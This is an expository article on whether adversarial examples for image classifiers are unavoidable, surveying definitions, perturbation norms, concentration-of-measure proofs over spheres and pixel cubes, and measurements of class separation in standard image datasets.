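# Are adversarial examples for image classifiers unavoidable? Proofs, camouflage and human vision

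## What adversarial examples are and what it would mean for them to be unavoidable

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its correct label hasn't changed. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda may label it "gibbon" after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers first reported the effect in image-recognition networks in 2013, and the defences they have developed since have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. They disagree about whether the problem lies in the networks built so far or in classification itself. Part of the disagreement is over the word "unavoidable", which can refer to at least four different claims.

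### Images as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore has 3,072 numbers, and one of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000. If every number runs from 0 to 1, the smaller image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and nearby points are images that hardly differ from it.

A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. An attacker starts from a correctly classified photograph and tries to cross the boundary in a step so short that the picture still shows the same thing.

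### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. Because the exact answer is hard to compute, they used a search that keeps both the size of the change and the network's loss low. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label the attacker wants. They made AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records a pixel value. They reported that the search succeeded on every image they tried.

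The size of a change does not explain why it fools a network. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Designed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Random sampling around an image would therefore almost never find adversarial examples, which the paper describes as low-probability "pockets".

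The pockets were not an accident of one training run either. The same group split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Images altered just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. An attack that is made against one observer and also fools another is said to transfer.

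Deliberate attacks on classifiers are older than these images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave the message readable. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits Biggio, Corona and colleagues with arriving at the 2013 method independently in the same year. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), describes attacks on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, as well as neural networks. Early spam filters simply add up weighted evidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that such linear classifiers have the same weakness, so the depth of a neural network is not the cause, or not the only one.

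### Budgets and attackers

Calling a classifier vulnerable means little without a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The size of the change is usually measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest norm the change may have.

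The two norms allow different kinds of change. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 each, which gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. But the attacker cannot change a single value from 0 to 1, even though the L2 distance would be only 1.

Neither norm measures what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm leaves the goldfinch recognisable. They also prove that finding a distance under which images of one class always lie closer to each other than to images of any other class is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a distance, one could label every new image correctly by its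 nearest labelled neighbour.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network itself, with all its parameters. In the standard formulation, given in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the attacker looks for the change δ, with norm at most ε, that maximises the network's loss on x + δ, measured against the correct label of the image x. In practice, the attacker computes which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the change back within the limit ε if it has exceeded it, and repeats. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance, as in the ostrich example.

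In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's answers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute network, craft adversarial images against it, and rely on those images to fool the target classifier too.

A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Robust accuracy can overstate how well a network resists attack, because a stronger attack may exist.

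### Three definitions and a perfect classifier

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observed that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They preferred a broad definition that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. This doesn't specify what counts as a mistake, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one, f the classifier's answer and c the correct label, each definition compares f(x′) with something different.

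By changing only 20 pixels, Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into an image that human labellers read as a 5. A perfect classifier, one that always gives the correct label, labels the original "3" and the altered image "5". A rigid classifier, trained to ignore changes of that size, labels both images "3" and so gets the altered one wrong.

| Definition | An adversarial example requires | Perfect classifier (3, then 5) | Rigid classifier (3, then 3) |
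|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | counts | does not count |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | does not count | counts |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | counts | does not count |

Two of the definitions therefore count a perfect classifier's correct answer as a failure. Diochnos and colleagues point out that under the error-region definition, no perturbation budget is large enough to produce an adversarial example against a perfect classifier, and they adopt that definition for this reason.

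Rigid classifiers exist. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was mathematically proven, for 87% of test images, to keep the original image's label under any change within an L-infinity budget of 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that budget so that people read them as different digits. On these images the classifier agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time. The guarantee held, but the budget was large enough to allow changes that turned one digit into another.

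The choice of definition rarely matters for small changes to photographs. The definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original image and the change leaves the correct label the same (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*). Accurate classifiers and tiny changes nearly always meet both conditions. The choice matters much more for theorems about all classifiers, because a theorem that includes perfect classifiers cannot use the error-region definition.

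### What "unavoidable" could mean

The weakest claim is that some input lies next to a decision boundary. This is true of any classifier that uses two labels, and Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the short proof. Take one point that the classifier labels a and another that it labels b, and walk in a straight line from the first to the second. Somewhere on the way the answer has to switch. Just before and just after the switch are two points with different labels, and they can be as close together as one likes, so no budget above zero is small enough to exclude them. (Real image files store pixel values in steps, and there the budget must allow at least one step.)

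Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that it is futile to try to certify robustness, that is, to prove that a classifier's answer stays constant around any given input. That seems too strong. In their own example, a classifier of single numbers switches its answer at 0.6946, and the nearest training point is at 0.7. The classifier's answer at that training point therefore survives any change smaller than 0.0054. Robustness to such changes fails only for inputs closer to the switch, which may never occur. They reply that a distribution of likely inputs is itself a guess and does not make the unlikely ones impossible. That is a fair warning about absolute guarantees, but even a perfect classifier switches its answer somewhere, so the switch is no evidence that a classifier gets any input wrong.

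The claim that most natural images lie close to a boundary is far stronger. It concerns the probability that an image drawn at random from those that cameras produce has an adversarial example within the budget. Soon after adversarial examples were discovered, some people suspected that the number of dimensions makes this likely. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* records a remark by David Choi, at a reading group in November 2014, that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body is very near its surface. For example, if the sides of a 3,072-dimensional cube are shortened by 1%, the smaller cube keeps only about four parts in a hundred trillion of the volume. If a classifier's regions are like that, almost every point in them is near an edge. It is doubtful that the same follows for photographs, since they fill the cube very unevenly. Theorems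 can show what follows from an assumption about how images are spread out, but testing that assumption requires measurements on real images.

One can also leave aside where images lie and claim that every network people can build and train has errors an attacker can find. This is a stronger claim than that such errors exist. Diochnos and colleagues note that their definitions require only that a bad point exists within reach, even if no feasible computation would locate it. The evidence for the stronger claim comes from attacks on actual networks, including those that have undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images attacked afresh at every step. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks of four designs, some with defences, and reached a 90% success rate against every one with small distortions. They leave open whether the cause is geometry or the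 design of the networks. No number of successful attacks would prove the claim, but one accurate network with a proof of robustness on nearly all natural images, at a sensible budget, would refute it. Theorems about a single type of network also bear on the claim. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves the result in its title, but "most" allows that training could reach an exception.

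The broadest claim is that an attacker can fool every observer, including people. Gilmer and colleagues assume that human vision can be deceived, for example by camouflage and disguise, and do not regard the concept of an adversarial example as specific to machine learning. Evidence for the claim would have to come from experiments on people and animals. Optical illusions already show that vision makes mistakes, so the experiments would have to show that small, designed changes to ordinary images can steer what a person sees.

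### When people supply the correct label

This last claim is awkward to state, because in image classification the correct label is usually whatever people say it is. If human labellers read the altered 3 as a 5, researchers conclude that the image is now a 5, not that the labellers were fooled. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if an adversarial example were defined as an input that machines and people label differently, nobody could make one for humans. They add that the definition cannot require the change to be imperceptible either, since a person perceives any change that alters what they take the image to be.

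Some tasks have a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on human judgment. For example, whether a number is prime doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and people in a hurry often get it wrong. A photograph with a perturbation added has no such standard, because it is no longer a picture of any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues therefore use the label that people gave to the clean image, and assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. In effect, they let viewers with unlimited time set the standard for viewers who see the image only briefly. Their result therefore concerns only hurried viewers, since viewers with unlimited time are right by definition. Camouflage avoids this difficulty because the correct answer is a fact about the scene, such as whether an animal is on the branch.

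## Proofs that cover every classifier: two spheres and the cube of all images

A theorem about every possible classifier must hold however the classifier is built or trained, so it can depend only on the inputs: which ones occur, how widely they spread, and how far an attacker may move them. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so the proofs use simpler collections of inputs. One of the simplest has two classes, each of which is the surface of a sphere.

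### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues gave neural networks a simple problem. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere the point is on, and the point's distance from the origin is enough to determine the answer.

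They trained a network on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that moves a point along its own sphere, so the correct answer can't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack reached a misclassified point after an average distance of 0.18. That is short for this sphere, where two random points typically lie about 1.4 apart and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

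Errors can be this rare and still this close to other points only in a high-dimensional space. When the researchers trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and at 0.18 in 500.

Their theorem gives the reason. Let p be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, assumed to be at least one half, and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is then at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below you. For p = 99% it is 2.33. Nothing else about the classifier enters the formula, which gives these limits in 500 dimensions:

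| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| none | no limit |

Doubling the distance therefore requires an error rate about ten thousand times lower. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this problem, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance from a typical point to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, so only a lower error rate could have increased the distance much.

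However, a classifier makes no errors on either sphere if it labels a point "inner" when its distance from the origin is below 1.15 and "outer" otherwise. An attacker who has to stay on the sphere can therefore never fool it. An attacker who may leave the sphere needs a step of at least 0.15, and the point then belongs to neither class. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the distance to the nearest error and so shows that a classifier with some errors is vulnerable. The theorem does not show that a classifier must have errors.

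Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares weighted sums of the inputs and adds the squares. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes. It classifies perfectly if the ellipsoid extends between 1 and 1.3 from the centre along every axis. With unlimited training data, the network learned such an ellipsoid and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its axes were too long or too short. These errors usually cancel out at a random point, but an attacker can search for the rare points where they add up.

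The researchers started this network at a perfect solution and continued training. Its average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again, because errors this rare hardly affect the average loss.

Other methods do better with less data. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that the two classes are perfectly separable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses the distances between points to separate the classes robustly from a modest number of examples. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. Moving a point slightly barely changes these distances, so features computed from them remain reliable under attack.

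It is debatable how much such an artificial problem tells us about images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay on adversarial examples, remarks that a person wouldn't need a million points to notice that every length is either 1 or 1.3. A commenter objected that most real categories have no smooth boundary to find, so failing to find one in a rare case where it exists matters little. The essayist replied that if training produces a warped boundary when the true one is a sphere, it will probably also produce one when the true boundary is complicated. That seems a reasonable guess about training, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable, because the warping was avoidable on the spheres.

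The formula also depends on the sphere being the same in every direction, and real data are not. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. They built a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So no theorem that uses only the error rate could explain why the network's errors were so close to the digits.

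### Concentration of measure, step by step

The theorem about the spheres is an example of concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills a sizable fraction of the space.

The squares of a point's coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. If we call one coordinate the point's height, almost every point has a height close to zero and therefore lies near the equator. The choice of coordinate was arbitrary, so the same holds for any equator.

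On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern half and all points within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, they cover almost 99%.

A half sphere is the least favourable case for an attacker. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other set that covers half of the sphere grows more slowly when one adds a border of fixed width. Sets with ragged edges or many separate pieces grow faster. An attacker can therefore be sure that a set of this size is near without knowing its shape.

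Errors usually cover much less than half of the space, so the proof needs one more step. Suppose the errors cover 1% of the sphere. Almost all of the sphere lies within some distance b of any region that covers at least half of it. Suppose b is large enough that less than 1% is left over. If at least half of the sphere were further than b from every error, some errors would still have to lie within b of that half, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the sphere lies within b of an error, and nearly all of it lies within 2b.

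Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied this two-step argument to any space with a distance and a probability distribution. The space's concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie further than b from a set holding at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The share within b + b₂ of an error is at least 1 − α(b₂).

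To complete the argument, one needs spaces in which α(b) falls quickly. Mathematicians already knew many, including the sphere, the cube, bell-curve distributions in many dimensions, and any list of independent random numbers. The distance between two such lists is the number of entries that differ. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent random numbers, as many as a small colour image has, and a classifier mislabels 1% of such inputs. The bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use then implies that an attacker can cause an error on 99% of inputs by changing at most 169 of the numbers in each.

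The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. It also makes a strong assumption about the data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether images form a concentrated space to later work.

### The cube of all images

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, and their average brightness illustrates concentration in that cube. If each of the 3,072 values of an image is random and independent of the others, bright and dark values nearly cancel out, and the average is almost always very close to 0.5. Suppose a classifier answers "light" if the average is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. For more than 99.9% of these random images, an L2 change of 1 is enough to switch the answer.

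Other ways of dividing the cube hardly help, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved. Their theorem treats a class of images as a probability distribution over the cube. Let U be the peak density of the class, where a density of 1 everywhere would mean that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Take any classifier that assigns the class no more than half of the cube, and draw an image at random from the class. With probability at least

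1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image as it stands or gives a different label to some image within an L2 distance of ε. (The printed theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified this as a typo, and the proof supports the formula above.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. Spread over 3,072 values, an L2 distance of 1 is an average (root-mean-square) change of about 4.6 of the 255 steps in an image file. By comparison, two random points in this cube lie about 22.6 apart. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so the same bound holds at ε = 1 for an image of 400 by 400 pixels, where that distance is an average change of less than half a step per value.

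The part of the cube that the classifier does not assign to the class covers at least half of the cube, so by concentration nearly every point lies within ε of it. An image is safe only if it lies in the remainder, which has volume at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If the class has peak density U, an image drawn from it lands there with probability at most U times that volume.

Setting U = 1 makes the arithmetic simple, but images from a class with that density are pure static, and two such classes would be identical. A classifier that gives such a class no more than half of the cube would mislabel at least half of the class's images without any attack. The theorem is more interesting for classes that a classifier can tell apart. If two classes divide the cube evenly, U is 2 and the guarantee at ε = 1 is still 98.6%. If ten classes do, U is 10 and the guarantee is 93.1%. A tighter version in the same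 paper, which accounts for how little of the cube each class occupies, raises that to 99.9%.

These figures hold for perfect classifiers too, because Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition. Under that definition, an attack succeeds even if it darkens a barely light image until it really is dark and the classifier correctly labels it dark. For a perfect classifier, the figures therefore establish only that the classes lie close together. Concluding that the classifier makes mistakes requires a further premise, that such small changes never alter what an image shows.

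The guarantee also weakens quickly as the class becomes denser. At ε = 1, the theorem guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 145. A larger budget raises this limit, but the density can still be far above it. For example, if the images of a class merely avoid the brightest tenth of the range, all 3,072 values lie between 0 and 0.9. The images then occupy at most 0.9 to the power 3,072 of the cube, so U is at least 10¹⁴⁰ and the formula is negative even at ε = 10. Whether the theorem guarantees anything for real image classes therefore depends mainly on how dense they are, which has to be measured.

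The theorem guarantees little for the L-infinity norm, which many attacks use. The formula is the same as for L2, and at a budget of 8/255 it gives a negative number even with U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues found sets in the cube that grow almost as slowly as the formula permits when an attacker may change each value only slightly, so the weak bound isn't due to a loose proof.

They also show that adding pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. If every pixel of a handwritten digit is replaced with a b by b block of identical pixels, a classifier for small images can handle the large ones by averaging each block, and a classifier for large images can handle the small ones by enlarging them first. Any limit on robustness at one size therefore implies a corresponding limit at the other. The L2 change needed to fool every classifier grows by a factor of b, and so does the norm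 of the image. The density of the class rises just enough to cancel the effect of the added dimensions.

### Images from a smooth generator

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) made the more realistic-sounding assumption that natural images arise the way image generators of the time made pictures. Those generators turned a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. The numbers were drawn from a bell curve, and a small change in them usually changed the picture only slightly.

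Any classifier of the images then also divides up the space of latent vectors. Concentration of measure holds in that space, so most latent vectors lie near one that leads to a different label. Let L be the largest factor by which the generator can stretch distances. If no class has more than half of the probability, a change of size 2L is enough to switch the classifier's label on more than 80% of images. If the units are chosen so that images are on average as long as their latent vectors, a typical image has a norm of about √d, where d is the number of latent dimensions. 2L is small compared with this norm if d is large and the generator is smooth.

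In this theorem, the altered image is also one that the generator can produce. An attacker who can use any image has more freedom, but Fawzi and colleagues show that a defender can limit this advantage by replacing each incoming image with the nearest one the generator can make and classifying that image instead. An unrestricted attack then requires a change at least half as large as that required by an attack confined to the generator's images.

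Their proof also yields a theorem about transfer. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, for most images a single small change switches both answers. A classifier is hardest to attack when its boundary is flat in the latent space, and much easier to attack when its boundary divides that space like a checkerboard.

The same paper calculates the bound for a generator with 100 latent dimensions trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Any classifier can be fooled on at least a quarter of the images this generator produces by changes of at most 10% of the typical image norm. In tests, an ordinary network was fooled on a quarter of the images by changes of only 0.02% of the norm, and an adversarially trained network by changes of 0.2%. The bound is 50 to 500 times larger than these changes, so it cannot be the main cause of the networks' weakness.

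Fawzi and colleagues count any change in the classifier's answer, so their theorem applies to people as well. They conclude that either natural images don't come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, or tiny changes would switch human answers on most of them. With 100 latent dimensions, the bound is loose enough that natural images could come from a smooth generator and human vision could still withstand tiny changes. The theorem therefore can't settle whether people are vulnerable until someone knows which kind of generator, if any, describes natural images.

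### Every possible image, and every class but one

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a theorem about all images, so they need no assumption about natural ones. They consider every n by n pixel image that a file can store, counting each once. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of the total. Since classes don't overlap, at most one can be too large to qualify.

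Their theorem limits how much of an interesting class can be robust. In images of n by n pixels, for any positive number c, less than a fraction 2·exp(−2c²) of the class keeps its label under every change of cn + 2 pixels. This fraction is 2.2% for c = 1.5, so in images of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker can move all but 2.2% of any interesting class out of it by changing 50 of the 1,024 pixels. In images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 1,502 out of a million are enough. The attacker may change these pixels completely, even from black to white, so the change can be plainly visible although it affects few pixels. For small colour images stored in the usual 256 steps, changes within an L2 distance of about 3.4 have the same effect.

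The proof treats images as points in a network and links any two that differ in a single value. Suppose a large part of a class were robust, meaning that every image within some number of links of that part also belonged to the class. By concentration of measure, the surroundings of any sizeable set are much bigger than the set itself, so the class would have to be larger than it is, which is a contradiction.

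Dai and Gifford also show that nobody can improve the result by much. Their example classifier separates light images from dark ones by total brightness. A random image's total usually differs from the midpoint by an amount proportional to n, and changing one value shifts the total by at most 1, so an attacker usually needs a number of changes proportional to n. A proof of greater vulnerability would have to use some further property of the classifier.

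Dai and Gifford apply the theorem to people. They imagine a person in a room with a screen. The person sees each image only once and gives it one label or none, and a computer repeats that decision if the image comes back. This arrangement is a classifier, so the theorem covers it. They assume that at least half of all possible images look like static and get no label. All labelled images together then form an interesting class, and a small change can turn most of them into images the person would not label.

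They see line drawings as the everyday form of this result. A few thin strokes change a small share of the pixels, yet a parachute drawn over random static is clearly a parachute. They conclude that if people respond to certain small changes, a computer vision system that sees as people do should respond to them too, and that trying to make it robust to every small change would be a mistake.

### Mostly noise

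The difficulty is that "most images" counts every possible image equally. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, and nearly all of them are static. Even within a class such as "parachute", each clear photograph has vastly more versions with a little noise, and more again with a lot of noise, up to the point where a person no longer sees a parachute. Almost the whole class sits near that point, so changing a few pixels is enough to push most of its images past it. The 2.2% of exceptions could include every photograph of a parachute ever taken.

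A simple classifier shows that photographs can be robust even when almost all other images with the same label are not. Suppose it stores photographs of 3,072 values each, with photographs of different objects always at least 10 apart in L2 distance. It gives a new image the label of any stored photograph within a distance of 2, and otherwise rejects it as unrecognised. In so many dimensions, almost all of the volume of a ball of radius 2 is very close to its surface. Nearly every image that the classifier accepts is therefore a tiny change away from rejection, as the theorem requires. But the stored photographs are at the centres of these balls, so no change smaller than 2 alters their labels.

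This classifier would be useless in practice because it would reject almost every new photograph, but it shows that Dai and Gifford's theorem is compatible with complete robustness on the images that matter. The same objection applies to the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues when U is close to 1, but not to the theorems of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody and of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, which weight images by how often they occur. These two theorems depend instead on whether natural images are as spread out as the proofs assume.

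### Pushing an image into rejection

The stored photographs also show how the exempt class limits the theorem. In the room with the screen, the one class too large to be "interesting" is the class of images without a label. The theorem therefore shows that an attacker can move most labelled images out of the labelled set, but not that the attacker can change an image's label from panda to gibbon. In the example, an attacker who starts from a stored photograph needs a change of at least 8 to get the label of a different object, because a wide band of rejected images separates any two objects.

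Shafahi and colleagues recognise that their guarantee of adversarial examples may no longer apply if a classifier can answer "don't know", because the part of the cube with real labels can then be very small. They add that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" class. How serious this is depends on the use. Leaving a picture unsorted in a photo album does little harm, but a car that fails to recognise a stop sign may drive past it. A refusal is also a different kind of failure from the confident wrong answers that made adversarial examples famous, and a system can respond to it by asking a person.

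Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the concentration argument to targeted attacks, but their theorem does not close this gap when the rejection class is large. They found that if the target class fills a reasonable share of the cube, reaching it requires only a slightly larger change to the image than leaving the original class, and the difference becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows. When static and everything like it is rejected, each real label is left with a minute part of the cube, so the theorem's condition fails and the extra distance need not be small.

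### An ill-posed question

After proving their theorems, Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed". They argue that every classification problem has some limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, and that this limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the norm used to measure the change. They think the limits for complex images in many dimensions may be much worse than people expect, but they also say that nobody can calculate the limits for real images, because nobody can know their exact distribution.

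The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the sphere theorem cautiously, as "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". According to the book, the theorem alone probably does not explain the adversarial examples found in practice, and a robust classifier may exist even when known training methods fail to find it.

The question has a definite answer once you fix the data, the norm and the budget, so "ill-posed" is perhaps too strong. For the two spheres, perfect robust accuracy is possible at any budget if the attacker has to stay on the same sphere. For two classes that divide the cube evenly, with an L2 budget of 1, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 1.4% on both. Photographs lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on how tightly each class is packed and how far apart the classes are.

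## Whether photographs meet the assumptions of the proofs

The proofs about spheres and cubes apply to photographs only if photographs are spread out in the way the proofs assume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what a collection of images must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer depends on how little space each class takes up and how far apart the classes are.

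### Two conditions on the data

Suppose that all images lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its surface. Call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can get a wrong label for at most a share δ of them. Pal and colleagues prove that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, which means that there is a region S with

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε)

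Here q(S) is the share of the class's images that lie in S, n is the number of dimensions, and C is the volume of the whole region the classifier assigns to the class. In words, nearly all of the class's images must fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows.

In the proof, an image can withstand every attack only if it lies inside the region with its label, at least ε from the surface. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface, so removing a layer of thickness ε leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. For nearly all images in a class to withstand every attack, nearly all of them must lie in the part that remains.

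Pal and colleagues called such classes "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues called them "localized" instead, because "concentrated" is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which has almost the opposite implication.

Localization isn't enough for robustness, since all the classes could sit in the same tiny region. The second condition therefore concerns the gaps between them. Let S_k be the region that holds nearly all of class k. For every class k,

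q_k(all points within 2ε of another class's region) ≤ γ

so at most a share γ of each class lies close to the territory of another. If the classes meet this condition and each has at least a share 1 − δ of its images in its own region, an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier exists. It gives the label k to everything within ε of S_k, except for points that are also within ε of another class's region.

A gap of ε between classes is not enough in general, although Pal and colleagues suspect it might be able to replace the 2ε gap. If two images from different classes are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, and any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of them.

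In one example from Pal and colleagues, two classes of images lie on a sphere of radius 1. The images of class A all lie within 0.1 of a chosen point, the pole, measured along the surface, and every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The images of class B cover the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class A has no upper limit at the pole, so the theorem that Shafahi and colleagues proved for spheres guarantees nothing about class A. With the decision boundary at the edge of class A, a step of 0.01 fools the classifier on 10% of class A and almost none of class B.

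Moving the boundary to 0.8 from the pole makes the classifier much harder to fool. In 500 dimensions, almost all of class B lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. A step of 0.5 then causes errors on no images in class A and on fewer than one in 100 million in class B. Gilmer and colleagues found errors everywhere on a sphere with just as many dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone does not make adversarial examples unavoidable.

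Pal and colleagues think natural images probably meet both conditions. They argue that people are a fairly robust classifier of photographs, and that by their own theorem this is possible only if the classes are localized. They also argue that a small change to a picture of a dog doesn't turn it into a picture of a cat, so the classes must be apart. This is plausible, but it assumes that people withstand designed changes, which is part of the dispute. They add that the classes' regions may have very complicated shapes, and that a network may learn them well enough to be accurate but not robust.

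### Distances between classes in standard datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had already measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label in four image datasets. The last column below gives half the smallest distance in each dataset. Below this perturbation budget, no two training images with different labels can be changed into the same image.

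| Dataset | Budget in usual experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The researchers first set aside a few faulty images. In SVHN, for example, one picture appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

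Yang and colleagues then prove that if two classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class has perfect robust accuracy at a budget of r. They conclude that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these image collections.

The distances are weaker evidence than they look. Two images are close in the L-infinity norm only if all of their values nearly match, which rarely happens with unrelated photographs, and two photographs of dogs are usually far apart too. When the researchers assigned labels at random, the smallest distances shrank, so the labels do make some difference. But near-copies of the same picture could explain this, since they normally share a label and random labelling can give them different ones.

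The theorem also depends on the distance to the whole class, including photographs nobody has taken yet. A new picture of a dog may be closer to a stored picture of a cat than to any stored picture of a dog. Pal and colleagues ran a similar check on the CIFAR-10 test images and note that the result also holds only for those images, not for the distribution they came from.

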